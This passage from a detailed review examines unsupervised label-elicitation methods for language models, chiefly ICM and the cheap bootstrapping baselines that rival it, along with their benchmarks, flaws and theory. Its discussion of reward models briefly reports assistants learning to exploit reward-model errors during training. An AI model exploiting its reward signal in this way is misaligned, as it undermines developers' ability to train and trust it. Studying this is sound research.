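Three other experiments varied parts of the method, including the starting labels. ICM starts from eight random labels, so an unlucky start could in principle lead it to labels that are the reverse of the truth. With Llama 8B on TruthfulQA, the researchers compared random starting labels with eight correct ones and eight wrong ones. Random and correct labels gave similar average accuracy, though results varied slightly more with random labels. Even eight wrong labels caused only a moderate drop, which the researchers attribute to the search's ability to revise earlier labels. Eight examples are also a small part of a set that grows to hundreds, and the meanings of "True" and "False" favour using them the right way round.

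Removing the consistency rules made TruthfulQA results moderately worse. On Alpaca the rules were crucial, because without them the search almost always gave every pair the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to performance and that consistency mainly prevents this failure. The TruthfulQA evidence is weaker than it seems, since Shrivastava and colleagues later found that the consistency rule in the released code could leak information about the correct answers on that dataset.

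On TruthfulQA, ICM matched gold labels with Llama 70B but fell moderately short of them with Llama 8B. The researchers expected this, because ICM can only elicit what a model already knows, whereas training on gold labels can also teach it something new. But ICM nearly matched gold labels on GSM8K even with the 8B model, so the gap seems to depend more on what a model already represents about the task than on its size.

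Another group, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, tested ICM on moral judgement in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They ran it on four base models and used crowd workers' labels as the correct answers. On ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by moral theory, Llama 70B beat Llama 8B by about 12 points on average. But the much smaller Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B performed about as well overall as Llama 70B. ICM raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons, where the model must choose which of two situations is more pleasant.

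In this study, ICM's labels did less well on ETHICS than models fine-tuned on human labels. Fine-tuning the base models on ICM's labels closed the gap on most of the moral theories. However, according to the paper's description of its baselines, the chat versions of the models were fine-tuned on human labels, while ICM used the base versions. The human-label ceiling therefore differs from ICM in its starting model as well as its labels.

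Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM cut errors on a test of social bias to 4.1%, from 12.0% for base models and 9.9% for chat models. The test contains 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay" and counts how often a model affirms the right. A labeller that called every statement "True" would therefore make no errors. Mutual predictability favours this degenerate solution, so the low error rate could reflect either less bias or a partial collapse towards uniform labels. Adding some false statements to the test would distinguish the two.

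### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed the sun-poem task to make ICM fail, and ICM did no better than guessing on it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better.

The researchers attribute this result to the preference not being salient to the model. The sun labelling might still score as high as any other, because mutual predictability conditions each label on all the others and so does not penalise the initial choice of an odd rule. A model that had picked up the sun rule from dozens of labelled pairs could predict the remaining labels very well. The search does not reach the sun labelling because it builds its labels from the model's own judgements.

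An accuracy of 50% on this task could also come from coherent labels for a quality unrelated to the sun, such as vividness, rather than from random labels. A commenter under the ICM announcement who was replicating the method reported something similar. Every 100 calls, the commenter had the model explain how it was sorting the examples. On TruthfulQA, the model described one group as supported by evidence and the other as myths. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it described the split as restraint and principle against assertiveness and risk-taking for a moral end. The commenter compared this to PCA. The explanations may not match how the model chose its labels, but they suggest that ICM finds a coherent way to divide the examples even when a dataset has no obvious right answer.

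The sun task is a mild case because anyone with a few labels could see that the score is at chance. On a real task, a plausible but wrong concept could score well above chance, which would make the error harder to notice.

### Leaked labels and memorised answers

Wen and colleagues called their results "suspiciously close to training with actual labels" and checked whether the method was using those labels by accident. They reran the experiments on different datasets, and they ran the algorithm on a copy of the data in a new file without the labels. One co-author also replicated the findings independently on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code.

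These are sensible checks against the most obvious mistake, but deleting the label column does not remove information that enters another way, such as through the TruthfulQA consistency rule. A successful replication inside the team also does not show whether outsiders can reproduce the method, and Shrivastava and colleagues could not do so on Alpaca with the released code.

Another worry is data contamination. GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public, so the Llama models may have seen the answers during pretraining, in which case ICM would be eliciting memorised answers. The researchers cannot inspect Llama's training data, so they offer indirect evidence against contamination. The base models score close to chance zero-shot, and the true-or-false format differs from the datasets' published format. Earlier work found that training with random rewards improved the benchmark scores of Qwen models,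 a sign of leaked test data, but not those of Llama models. The Claude model that labelled the data for the Claude assistant was not pretrained on those data.

The argument from zero-shot scores is the weakest of these, because it conflicts with the method's premise. If a base model can be able to judge a solution and still answer at random when asked, it can also have memorised the solution and still answer at random. The argument from the change of format has a similar problem, since a model that has memorised the right answer to a problem can use it to judge a proposed answer. The Claude data are better evidence that ICM can work without contamination, but they don't show whether the two gold-label comparisons were free of it.

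Contamination alone would probably not make ICM falsely appear to match the ceiling. The gold-label model has the same pretraining, so memorised answers would raise its score as well as ICM's, and the fraction of the gap recovered might hardly change. But contamination would make these benchmarks weaker evidence about tasks without an answer key, where the model has no published answers to remember.

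## Internal coherence maximisation compared with human labels

The Alpaca training set has no gold labels, so Wen and colleagues compared ICM there with a model trained on ordinary human preference labels. They also compared ICM with human supervision on two other tasks, guessing an author's gender from a blog post and training a complete chat assistant. ICM did better on Alpaca and on author gender. For the assistant, the June 2025 version of the paper reported that ICM beat human labels, and the January 2026 revision reported that it matched them.

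### Human labels on both sides of the Alpaca test

The Alpaca labels record which of two chatbot replies people preferred. One person judged each training pair, and the label for each test pair is the majority choice of four people. In the revision, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0% after training on ICM's labels and 65.5% after training on the human labels.

The lead of 2.5 points is about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. A score near 67% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the two models' errors were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points. Both models answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but the published averages are not enough to calculate it. ICM is probably ahead by a small margin.

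People often disagree about such replies, so both scores are better than they look. The original Alpaca data give only one reply per instruction, so the labels probably come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which collected human preferences for Alpaca instructions. The project tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 70% of the time. Even among these 16, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. The model trained on human labels therefore predicts a group's vote about as well as one person does, and the ICM model does slightly better.

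A perfect judge would score only 83% on this test if every pair has a better reply and each annotator independently picks it with probability 0.74. Under these assumptions, a majority of three annotators picks the better reply 83% of the time, and another annotator agrees with that majority in 0.74 × 0.83 + 0.26 × 0.17, or 66%, of cases, as Dubois and colleagues found. A majority of four is also right 83% of the time if a coin toss settles ties, though the 2025 paper gives no rule for them. A score of 68.0% would then correspond to picking the better reply about 77% of the time, and 65.5% to about 73%.

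Alpaca's test labels come from the vote of four annotators, so a model loses a point whenever it correctly disagrees with that vote. The test therefore cannot show that a model judges replies better than the group does. If ICM "exceeds" human supervision on Alpaca, its labels predict the group's vote better than one annotator's labels do. That is useful to a developer who wants to save money on annotation, but it is weak evidence of how well ICM would work on tasks that people cannot judge.

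On Alpaca, the annotators' shared habits also count as correct answers. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers preferred longer replies. A model that has learned from internet text that people like long answers could gain points by choosing them, whether or not they are more helpful. A commenter under Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM said their own hopes for the method depended on how it does when a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else. Alpaca's labels mark the answer people want to hear as correct.

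Training on majority votes or on more labels could have strengthened the human baseline. Majority votes would have shown how much of its deficit came from the errors of single annotators. If more labels brought a gain like the ten points that Shrivastava and colleagues got from the full training set, human labels would be well ahead of ICM.

The revision adds a baseline that uses a stronger model, GPT-4o, as the annotator. GPT-4o judged each training pair ten times, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on the majority verdicts. Llama then scored 65.2% on Alpaca, almost the same as with human labels. The researchers suggest that human data may limit what commercial models learn about helpfulness. Dubois and colleagues had already found that GPT-4, with their basic prompt, agreed with a human majority 65% of the time, about as often as a person did. Neither result explains why ICM does better.

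ICM's lead on Alpaca is also hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the released code, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. They confirmed with ICM's authors that they had used the same settings, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

### Guessing an author's gender

The answer key for the gender task comes from bloggers' own reports of their gender, not from annotators' opinions. The posts are from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a public collection. The model reads two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and decides which is more likely to be the man's. Wen and colleagues chose the task to measure an ability that they expected base models to have and people to lack, and they note that improving gender prediction was not their aim.

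To measure human ability, five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, each judged the same 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs. They were right 60% of the time on the test pairs and 53.8% on the training pairs. The training figure seems to average the five annotators' individual answers, because it matches 129 correct judgements out of 240, and no whole number out of 48 gives 53.8%. If the 60% is also such an average, a majority vote of the five would score about 68%, provided their errors were independent.

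ICM scored 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for gold labels. A human score of 60% on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap with ICM. A majority vote is also unlikely to close it. The base model could do better than people even without ICM, since its zero-shot accuracy was about 65%, or 75% according to Shrivastava and colleagues.

These results are good evidence that the model is better than these five people at the task and that ICM elicits that ability about as well as correct labels do, because the annotators did not set the test. The comparison with training on human labels is much weaker evidence. The researchers put the 48 human-labelled pairs into the prompt as worked examples, but only 53.8% of the labels were right, barely better than chance. The GPT-4o labels in the revision are a more demanding baseline. Llama scored 77.0%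 after training on them, less than three points behind ICM.

### Training an assistant, twice

Wen and colleagues then tested whether ICM could replace human labels in training a commercial assistant. Developers often train a reward model first and then use reinforcement learning. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each attempt at a prompt is called an episode.

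In both versions of the paper, the researchers trained one reward model on ICM's labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, and then trained an assistant against each. These human labels set a higher bar than Alpaca's. In 2025, a reward model trained on the production data did much better than one trained on Alpaca, which the researchers put down to better labels and more complex examples. The two versions differ in almost everything else:

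| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the ICM reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Model trained as the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Preference pairs | nearly 400,000 | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement-learning episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Judge of the assistants | reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | reward model for Claude 4 Opus |
| ICM assistant against the human-supervised one | won 60% of comparisons | even on average |

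In 2025, researchers used ICM to label only 6,000 pairs. They trained a first reward model on these, used it to label the remaining pairs, and trained the final reward model on the whole set. The final model was 75.0% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 72.2% for the one trained on human labels. The researchers concluded that they were the first to show it was possible to "exceed human supervision in realistic settings at production scale".

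That claim was too strong for the evidence even in 2025. Both assistants were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Wen and colleagues expected this because the released model had trained for much longer, on much more data and with a stronger reward model. ICM had therefore beaten only a small-scale version of human supervision. Wen and colleagues also acknowledged that using Claude 3 Haiku for the reward model but Claude 3.5 Haiku for the assistant was an oversight.

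The revision corrects the mismatch and extends reinforcement learning more than twelvefold. Its abstract drops the claim that the reward model and the assistant outperform their human-supervised counterparts, and now states that the assistant matches its counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better on mathematics and coding, where answers are clearly right or wrong. In June 2026, Wen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's research blog still gave only the 2025 result.

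An average score depends on how much weight each category gets. *RewardBench* (2024) divides its main dataset into Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and instructions that differ subtly), Safety and Reasoning (mathematics and code). According to the counts in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), these contain 358, 456, 740 and 1,431 items. Reasoning makes up 48% of the items but a quarter of the categories, so averaging over items would favour the human-supervised assistant more than averaging over categories. A developer who mainly wanted a coding assistant would have reason to prefer the human labels whatever the average.

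### How many human labels

The revision also tests reward models directly, with 512 or 5,000 preference pairs and two sizes of model. RewardBench pairs a good reply with a bad one for each prompt, and a reward model is correct if it scores the good one higher. The average accuracies are below. For 512 human labels, the revision reports only how far the results fall below those of ICM with 5,000 pairs (15.2% and 6%). These figures could be percentage points or proportions, so the ranges below cover both readings.

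| Training data | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, 512 pairs | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 512 human labels | 0.54–0.60 | 0.73–0.75 |
| ICM, 5,000 pairs | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 5,000 human labels | slightly below ICM | above ICM |

The researchers emphasise the comparison between ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs and training on 512 human labels, in which ICM does better on both models. This comparison is fair when labels are expensive, since unlabelled pairs cost little and a developer could use far more than 5,000 of them, but it gives ICM about ten times as much data. With 512 pairs each, ICM still does better on Claude 3.5 Haiku and is roughly level with human labels on Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 each, human labels do better on Claude 4 Sonnet.

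Human labels outperformed ICM mainly on two difficult parts of the benchmark, Chat Hard and a set of mathematics questions. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these parts, but Claude 4 Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. The researchers give the same explanation as they do for Llama 8B's result on TruthfulQA, which is that ICM cannot add to what a model knows.

They still expect label-free methods to win once models are far better than people at the tasks in question, but their data do not yet support this. On ordinary assistant work in 2026, moving from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude 4 Sonnet improved ICM by about ten points, but it improved training on human labels even more. As a result, ICM's lead over training on 512 labels shrank, and it fell behind training on 5,000. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the pattern may reverse on tasks where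 the human labels are bad, as they were on author gender.

### A reward model as judge

The researchers tested the assistants on prompts from RewardBench but did not use its human-checked answer key, which is meant for testing reward models. The assistants wrote new replies, and the reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored them. In 2025, the reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored replies in head-to-head comparisons.

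These judges were probably trained largely on human preferences. According to the 2025 paper, the preference data behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku had high-quality human labels, and Anthropic probably used similar data for its larger models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), calls a reward model "just a vibe check" that favours the kinds of replies human raters tend to like. If that is right, the 2025 result means that an assistant trained without human preferences did better when judged by a model trained on them.

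The judge could be biased in either direction. It may share biases with the human-labelled data, which would favour the human-supervised assistant and make ICM's results more impressive. It also belongs to the same model family as the model that supplied ICM's labels, so the two may favour the same kinds of reply for reasons that people would not share. Asking people to compare the assistants' replies would help to separate these effects, and the researchers could also have checked the mathematics answers and run the code.

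Dubois and colleagues ranked eleven systems by how often each one's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model, once with human judges and once with a pool of language-model judges. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, so model judges are good at identifying which systems are much better than others. They were less reliable when systems were close. Human judges gave an assistant trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback a slightly higher win rate than ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), while the model judges gave ChatGPT a much higher one (61.4% against 46.8%). ICM's assistant and its human-supervised counterpart were close in the 2026 experiment, so a change of judge might put either of them ahead.

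In the 2026 experiment, reinforcement learning progressed faster with the ICM reward model, about 2.5 times as fast on Chat and Chat Hard. One possible reason is that a single model's labels are less noisy than those of many people. Dubois and colleagues found that assistants trained on human preferences improved up to a point and then got worse as they learned to exploit the reward model's errors. They saw no such decline with the much less variable labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. But when people judged the finished assistants, the one trained on those GPT-4 labels won 50% of its comparisons and the one trained on human labels won 55%. Faster progress against a consistent reward model therefore does not necessarily produce an assistant that people prefer.

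A reward model's average accuracy also doesn't show how serious its mistakes are. Commenters under Wen and colleagues' announcement disagreed about whether an overconfident reward model would make assistants more likely to exploit it. One argued that overconfidence matters much less than whether the model ever scores very bad replies far above very good ones. RewardBench accuracy counts that mistake the same as a narrow misjudgement between two acceptable replies. A reward model trained on ICM's labels could therefore match the accuracy of one trained on human labels and still be more or less dangerous to train against.

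## Random labels and other cheap methods that come close to gold labels

The ICM experiments did not show which parts of the method matter, and steps simpler than its search might account for most of the gain. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the parts of ICM, using the same datasets and base models as Wen and colleagues and similar settings. Several methods with no search came close to gold labels. They also found faults in the floor and ceiling baselines used to judge ICM's scores.

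### The cheap methods, step by step

Shrivastava and colleagues list five features that could explain ICM's performance:

- It starts by showing the model a few examples with random labels.
- It feeds the model's own predictions back into the prompt, so that better predictions lead to better prompts.
- It can reject a doubtful label, which may settle easy questions before hard ones.
- It forces the labels to obey logical rules.
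- It optimises mutual predictability.

The cheap methods leave out mutual predictability and use the other four features alone or in combination.

Random few-shot prompting draws a few training examples, labels half of them "True" and half "False" at random, and places them before the test question. The labels give the model no information about which claims are true, so the examples only show it what the claims look like and that it should answer "True" or "False". The main results use two examples.

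Bootstrapping reuses the model's predictions in three steps:

1. The model gives zero-shot verdicts on a random subset of the training examples.
2. The researchers draw eight of these verdicts, half "True" and half "False", and use them as worked examples while the model labels a new subset.
3. They use the new verdicts as worked examples in a longer prompt. It holds 128 examples if the model is to answer test questions directly, and 32 if it is to produce labels for fine-tuning.

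Starting from random labels instead of zero-shot verdicts made little difference. More rounds or longer prompts improved prompting by at most one or two points and did not improve fine-tuning.

Confident bootstrapping keeps only the model's 64 most confident "True" verdicts and 64 most confident "False" verdicts out of 512. This helps only if the more confident verdicts are more accurate. On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter of the zero-shot verdicts was much more accurate than average, and one round of confident bootstrapping beat one round of ordinary bootstrapping. On GSM8K and Alpaca, the confident verdicts were only slightly more accurate than average, and confident bootstrapping was only slightly better than ordinary bootstrapping. After two rounds, the advantage had mostly disappeared on every dataset.

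Enforced consistency removes contradictions among the verdicts on related claims. On Alpaca, the model scores both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and the claim with the higher score becomes "True". On GSM8K, the highest-scoring solution to a problem becomes "True" if its score is above zero, as does every other solution with the same answer. The rest become "False". Suppose three solutions give the answers 50, 50 and 40, with scores of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. Judged separately, the first and third would both be "True" even though their answers differ. The rule makes both solutions with the answer 50 "True" and the third "False". It also introduces some errors, because a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning is "False" in Wen and colleagues' gold labels.

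The researchers apply consistency only to training labels. Using it at test time would require several candidate answers to each question, which may not be available in practice. It would also make the GSM8K test set much easier, because every problem there has exactly two candidate solutions, one right and one wrong.

For fine-tuning, the researchers use one of these methods to label 512 training examples, fine-tune the model on them, and have the updated model label the next 512. After three passes through the training set, the model answers the test questions zero-shot. With random few-shot prompting, the model therefore trains on the labels it gives after seeing random labels, not on the random labels themselves.

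### Most of the gap closes without correct labels

Two of the methods recovered these shares of the gap, with ranges across datasets. For prompting, the gap is between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with a long prompt of gold-labelled examples. For fine-tuning, it is between the model's accuracy before fine-tuning and its accuracy after fine-tuning on gold labels.

| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
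|---|---|---|
| Random few-shot labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one point of prompting with gold labels, which left bootstrapping little room to improve. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels reached about 61% with four examples, while accuracy with gold labels kept rising to about 68% with 16. Bootstrapping needed two rounds to get much closer to the gold score. Fine-tuning on zero-shot verdicts with enforced consistency almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

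Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap between zero-shot prompting and gold labels is "not a very high bar". This gap reflects both whether the model can tell what the task is and whether it has good labels to learn from. Random labels can help only with identifying the task, yet they close more than half of the gap on all three main datasets. Much of what earlier comparisons counted as elicited knowledge therefore came from a clearer prompt.

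On GSM8K, the choice of floor makes a large difference. Four random labels improved on zero-shot prompting by about ten points, which puts the zero-shot score near 51%. A new method that scored 66% would recover 15 of the 17 points between zero-shot prompting and gold labels, or 88%. With random few-shot prompting as the floor, it would recover 5 of 7 points, or 71%. On Alpaca, the second calculation would be almost meaningless because random few-shot prompting and gold labels score about a point apart. Random few-shot prompting is as demanding a baseline here as the untrained probe was for CCS.

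Mutual predictability may still be useful. In bootstrapping, the model chooses each new label after reading earlier ones, so the finished set tends to be mutually predictable even without being optimised for that. The experiments show that explicitly searching for such a set adds little on these datasets. Wen and colleagues had in effect dropped the search when they scaled up. The version of ICM they used for their chat assistant relabels the data with fine-tuned models, which is close to consistent bootstrapping with fine-tuning. The assistant results are therefore better evidence for this family of methods than for the annealing search that the paper presents as its main algorithm.

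### More gold labels raise the ceiling

Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets of about 30,000 examples. The gold-label models gained ten points, while the alternatives to gold labels gained less, and most gained nothing. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

The collapse may be due more to repeated relabelling than to the amount of data. With batches of 512, the model relabels and retrains 15 times over three passes through 2,560 examples, but about 59 times in a single pass through 30,000. Each round trains on the previous round's mistakes. Labelling the whole training set once and then fine-tuning on those fixed labels prevented the collapse. But for consistent zero-shot labels, this worked much worse than repeated relabelling on the small sets, and for the other consistent methods,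 the large sets still brought no improvement over the small ones.

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the gain from gold labels to new learning, which a method that only elicits knowledge cannot match. On GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter model may get better at checking solutions. On Alpaca, where the labels record people's preferences, it may learn annotators' habits, such as favoring long replies. If so, the higher ceiling is a poor measure of what the model knew beforehand. It is still the relevant ceiling for a developer deciding whether to pay for 30,000 labels, because relying on the cheap methods would lose about ten points.

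### A stray space and a vanishing gap

The prompts in ICM's released code ended with a space, which makes a Llama model more likely to output a number next. Even when the model did answer the question, it assigned a higher probability to " True" with a leading space than to "True" without one, so the format reduced the probability of the intended answer. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random few-shot accuracy more.

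The fault makes the published comparison uneven. Shrivastava and colleagues ran their cheap methods with the corrected prompt but copied ICM's scores from the original paper, because they could not get ICM to work reliably. ICM might do better with the corrected prompt too. Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels work better as worked examples than equally accurate labels with random errors. The space may have exaggerated that advantage if it hurt prompts with random errors most. Nobody has rerun the comparison with the space removed.

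A researcher could have caught this mistake without labels, because the model's most probable next tokens after the faulty prompt were mostly numbers, even though the question was true-or-false.

The floor mattered most on author gender. The ICM paper reported accuracies of 65% for zero-shot prompting (the floor) and 80.5% for prompting with gold labels (the ceiling), while Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%. They do not know why the figures differ, though the prompt format may be part of the reason. The new figures shrink the gap between floor and ceiling from about 15 points to 3. ICM's reported accuracy of 79.7% recovers 95% of the original gap, (79.7 − 65) / (80.5 − 65), but 157% of the new one, (79.7 − 75) / (78 − 75). With the new gap, each further point of accuracy would add another 33 percentage points to the share recovered.

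On author gender, random few-shot prompting did much worse than zero-shot prompting. Its share of the gap was therefore negative, and the 53–93% range in the table excludes this task. The zero-shot prompt probably already made the question clear, so the random labels only contradicted the evidence in the posts. One round of bootstrapping matched gold-label prompting, so ICM has little to add.

### A consistency rule that uses the answers

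According to the ICM paper, the consistency rule for TruthfulQA is that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments instead required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels match, and opposite labels if they differ. This rule shows which answers belong in the same group, but not which group is true.

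One of the dataset's questions asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government. The candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are wrong. A model can easily reject the first three because they are capitals. Saint Petersburg is harder to reject because it is very large and not a capital. Under the rule, the four answers must share a label, so a model that rejects Rome must also reject Saint Petersburg. The rule reduces the number of possible labellings of the four answers from 16 to two.

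The rule also helps ICM in another way. If the search labels all four cities "True", the prompt contains four contradictory claims, which may make the model less confident in its other predictions and so lower the mutual predictability score. The "False" labelling has no such contradiction, so the correct labelling gets an advantage that doesn't depend on whether the model knows the answer.

The moderate drop on TruthfulQA when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule roughly indicates the size of the leak, though it also includes any legitimate help from consistency. The leak probably does not explain most of ICM's 31-point gain over zero-shot prompting on this dataset, but it could easily be larger than the one-point difference between ICM and gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to make their scores comparable, so their consistent methods benefit from the same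 leak on TruthfulQA, while plain bootstrapping and random few-shot prompting do not.

### Attempts to rerun ICM

Besides the failed Alpaca run, Shrivastava and colleagues tried the released code on author gender. Label accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%, so the final labels were no more accurate than the zero-shot baseline in the ICM paper.

The method evidently can work, since a co-author replicated it on a Claude model and Alizadeh and colleagues got gains on some moral-judgement tasks. But the failed runs make it harder to know how typical the published scores are. The original paper also leaves room for judgement in the settings. Wen and colleagues started with a weight of 50 on mutual predictability and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels. They chose the weight without looking at accuracy, which is fair, but another team could reasonably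 choose a different one.

Cost is another obstacle to replication. Because each calculation of mutual predictability runs the model once per labelled example, labelling n examples takes at least

1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n² / 2

runs. For 256 examples that is about 33,000, and for 512 it is about 131,000, so doubling the dataset multiplies the cost by four. With Llama 70B on four of Nvidia's H200 processors, 256 examples took hours. The cost of bootstrapping grows only in proportion to the number of examples. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with prompts of up to 128 examples, and in a few minutes with prompts of up to 32.

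The cost helps explain why Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the 30,000-example training sets, which is the largest gap in their critique. They could say only that ICM might fall behind gold labels there, as the cheap methods did. Wen and colleagues expect the opposite, arguing that unlabelled data are practically unlimited and that ICM's advantage over a small set of human labels is likely to grow as more of them are used. Their reward-model experiments support this only up to 5,000 pairs, and at that size human labels had already overtaken ICM on the stronger model.

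The closest thing to a reply from the ICM team is the January 2026 revision of their paper. It does not mention the cheap methods, the stray space or the failed reruns, perhaps because it came out within days of the critique. The dispute is partly internal, because Fabien Roger is an author of both the ICM paper and the critique. The critique acknowledges that its own tests were idealised, with roughly balanced classes, a clear right answer and no feature more salient than the truth. The same group removed those conditions in a follow-up study.

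### Why coherent labels can be good labels

Tianyi Qiu, another author of the critique, led a theoretical paper that tries to explain why both ICM and bootstrapping work. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* defines the coherence of a set of labels as

χ = Σₙ log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, labels 1 to n − 1)

where p is the pretrained model's probability for label yₙ on example xₙ. The model predicts the first label with nothing to go on, the second given the first, and so on. If the model's probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability, the order does not matter, and χ is the logarithm of the probability of all the labels together. Real language models obey these rules only approximately.

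The paper illustrates the idea with sauces. Suppose that 30% of people have mayonnaise on both their burger and their fries, and the other 70% divide equally among four combinations of other sauces, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is then the least popular choice for a burger, with 30% against 35% for mustard and 35% for everything else, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination. Zero-shot prompting resembles choosing each sauce separately, while a search for coherence resembles choosing the most probable combination.

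Unlike coherence, ICM's mutual predictability predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. The difference matters for sets that are unusual but self-contained. Suppose 1% of people use two rare sauces, always together. Each sauce predicts the other perfectly, so the pair gets the best possible mutual predictability score, 0, the same as mayonnaise on both. Its coherence is log₂ 0.01, or −6.6, against −1.7 for mayonnaise, because coherence also counts how improbable the first choice was. The paper argues that the two measures come close together when there are many examples, since a model that has already seen many labels learns little from a few more.

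Bootstrapping fits the same explanation. If a model labels examples one after another, drawing each label according to its probability given the previous ones, each complete set of labels appears with its joint probability under the model. Coherent sets therefore appear more often, without any search. The paper proves that this remains approximately true when the draws are slightly sharper or looser than the model's own probabilities. Shrivastava and colleagues' version works in batches and takes the more probable label each time, so the proof does not cover that version directly, but it suggests why bootstrapping and ICM reach similar results.

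The paper's reason for calling the whole pipeline semi-supervised, a term for combining labelled and unlabelled data, is that the supervision comes from pretraining. Let B be the text the model was pretrained on and A a set of labels for new examples. The rules of probability give

log P(A | B) + log P(B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A)

The search chooses the labels A that maximise P(A | B), where B is the pretraining text. Since B is fixed, this is the same as maximising P(A)P(B | A), which favours labels that are simple and make the pretraining text easy to predict. That text contains a vast number of questions that people had already answered. On this view, a few thousand gold labels work about as well as a model's own labels because they add little to the supervision the model already received in pretraining.

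A further result explains why simple labels should generalise. Suppose someone knows the correct labels for N randomly chosen examples. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy of any labelling on those N differs from its accuracy on all the examples by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

The quantity −χ is the labelling's description length in bits. With 1,000 known labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 15 percentage points for a labelling that takes 20 bits and 32 points for one that takes 100, so simpler labellings can benefit less from luck. But this guarantee needs N known labels, which in ICM can come only from pretraining.

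The theory is weakest at that step. Qiu and his co-authors conjecture, with only a heuristic argument, that searching for coherence alone, with no known labels for the task, amounts to this kind of regularised training. In their main theorem, they prove that a prior close to the source of the data gives the best guarantee, but this guarantee is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. They point out that a method with the best such guarantee can still do worse than others on ordinary tasks, and they have not compared theirs with alternatives. The theory also requires the true labelling to be more coherent, under the pretrained model, than a typical labelling drawn from that model. Otherwise, the search may converge on a labelling that is coherent but false.

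One of the paper's experiments shows how coherence can pull answers towards the wrong style. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and four emotional questions, then repeatedly rewrite each answer with the others in view. After 2,048 rounds the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones, and one described photosynthesis as part of a "sacred invitation". The answers had become more uniform, which coherence rewards. The researchers describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked and measured style, not accuracy.

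The theory may also help explain the collapse at 30,000 examples. The paper recommends retraining from the original model in each round and warns that continuing from the previous round's model usually ends in collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues continued fine-tuning from the updated model. The theory also suggests that coherence methods could benefit from many more unlabelled examples than they currently use, so a good test of the theory would be a run on the full training sets that restarts from the original model each round.

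The paper's own test on mathematics was much smaller. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 100 GSM8K problems and revised its answers over 40 rounds, using its other answers as context. Averaged over 100 runs, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Each run's best round averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through, but identifying that round requires an answer key. On separate test problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The experiment supports the claim that coherence improves accuracy, but it did not include a model trained on gold labels, so the evidence for matching supervised training comes from the ICM and bootstrapping results.

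## Datasets with misleading features, unbalanced labels and unanswerable questions

Label-free methods have achieved high scores mostly on benchmarks with balanced labels, clear right answers and no feature more salient than truth. Real tasks may lack all three properties. Most code an AI system writes will be harmless, some research questions will be too vague to settle, and a dataset may reflect a common misconception more strongly than the truth. Shrivastava and colleagues warned that their cheap methods might fail in that last case. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, five of the same six researchers, built datasets that each lack one of these properties and ran the standard methods on them, keeping the correct labels for grading.

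### Six altered datasets

| Dataset | What the model judges | What the researchers changed or exploited | Llama 3.1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
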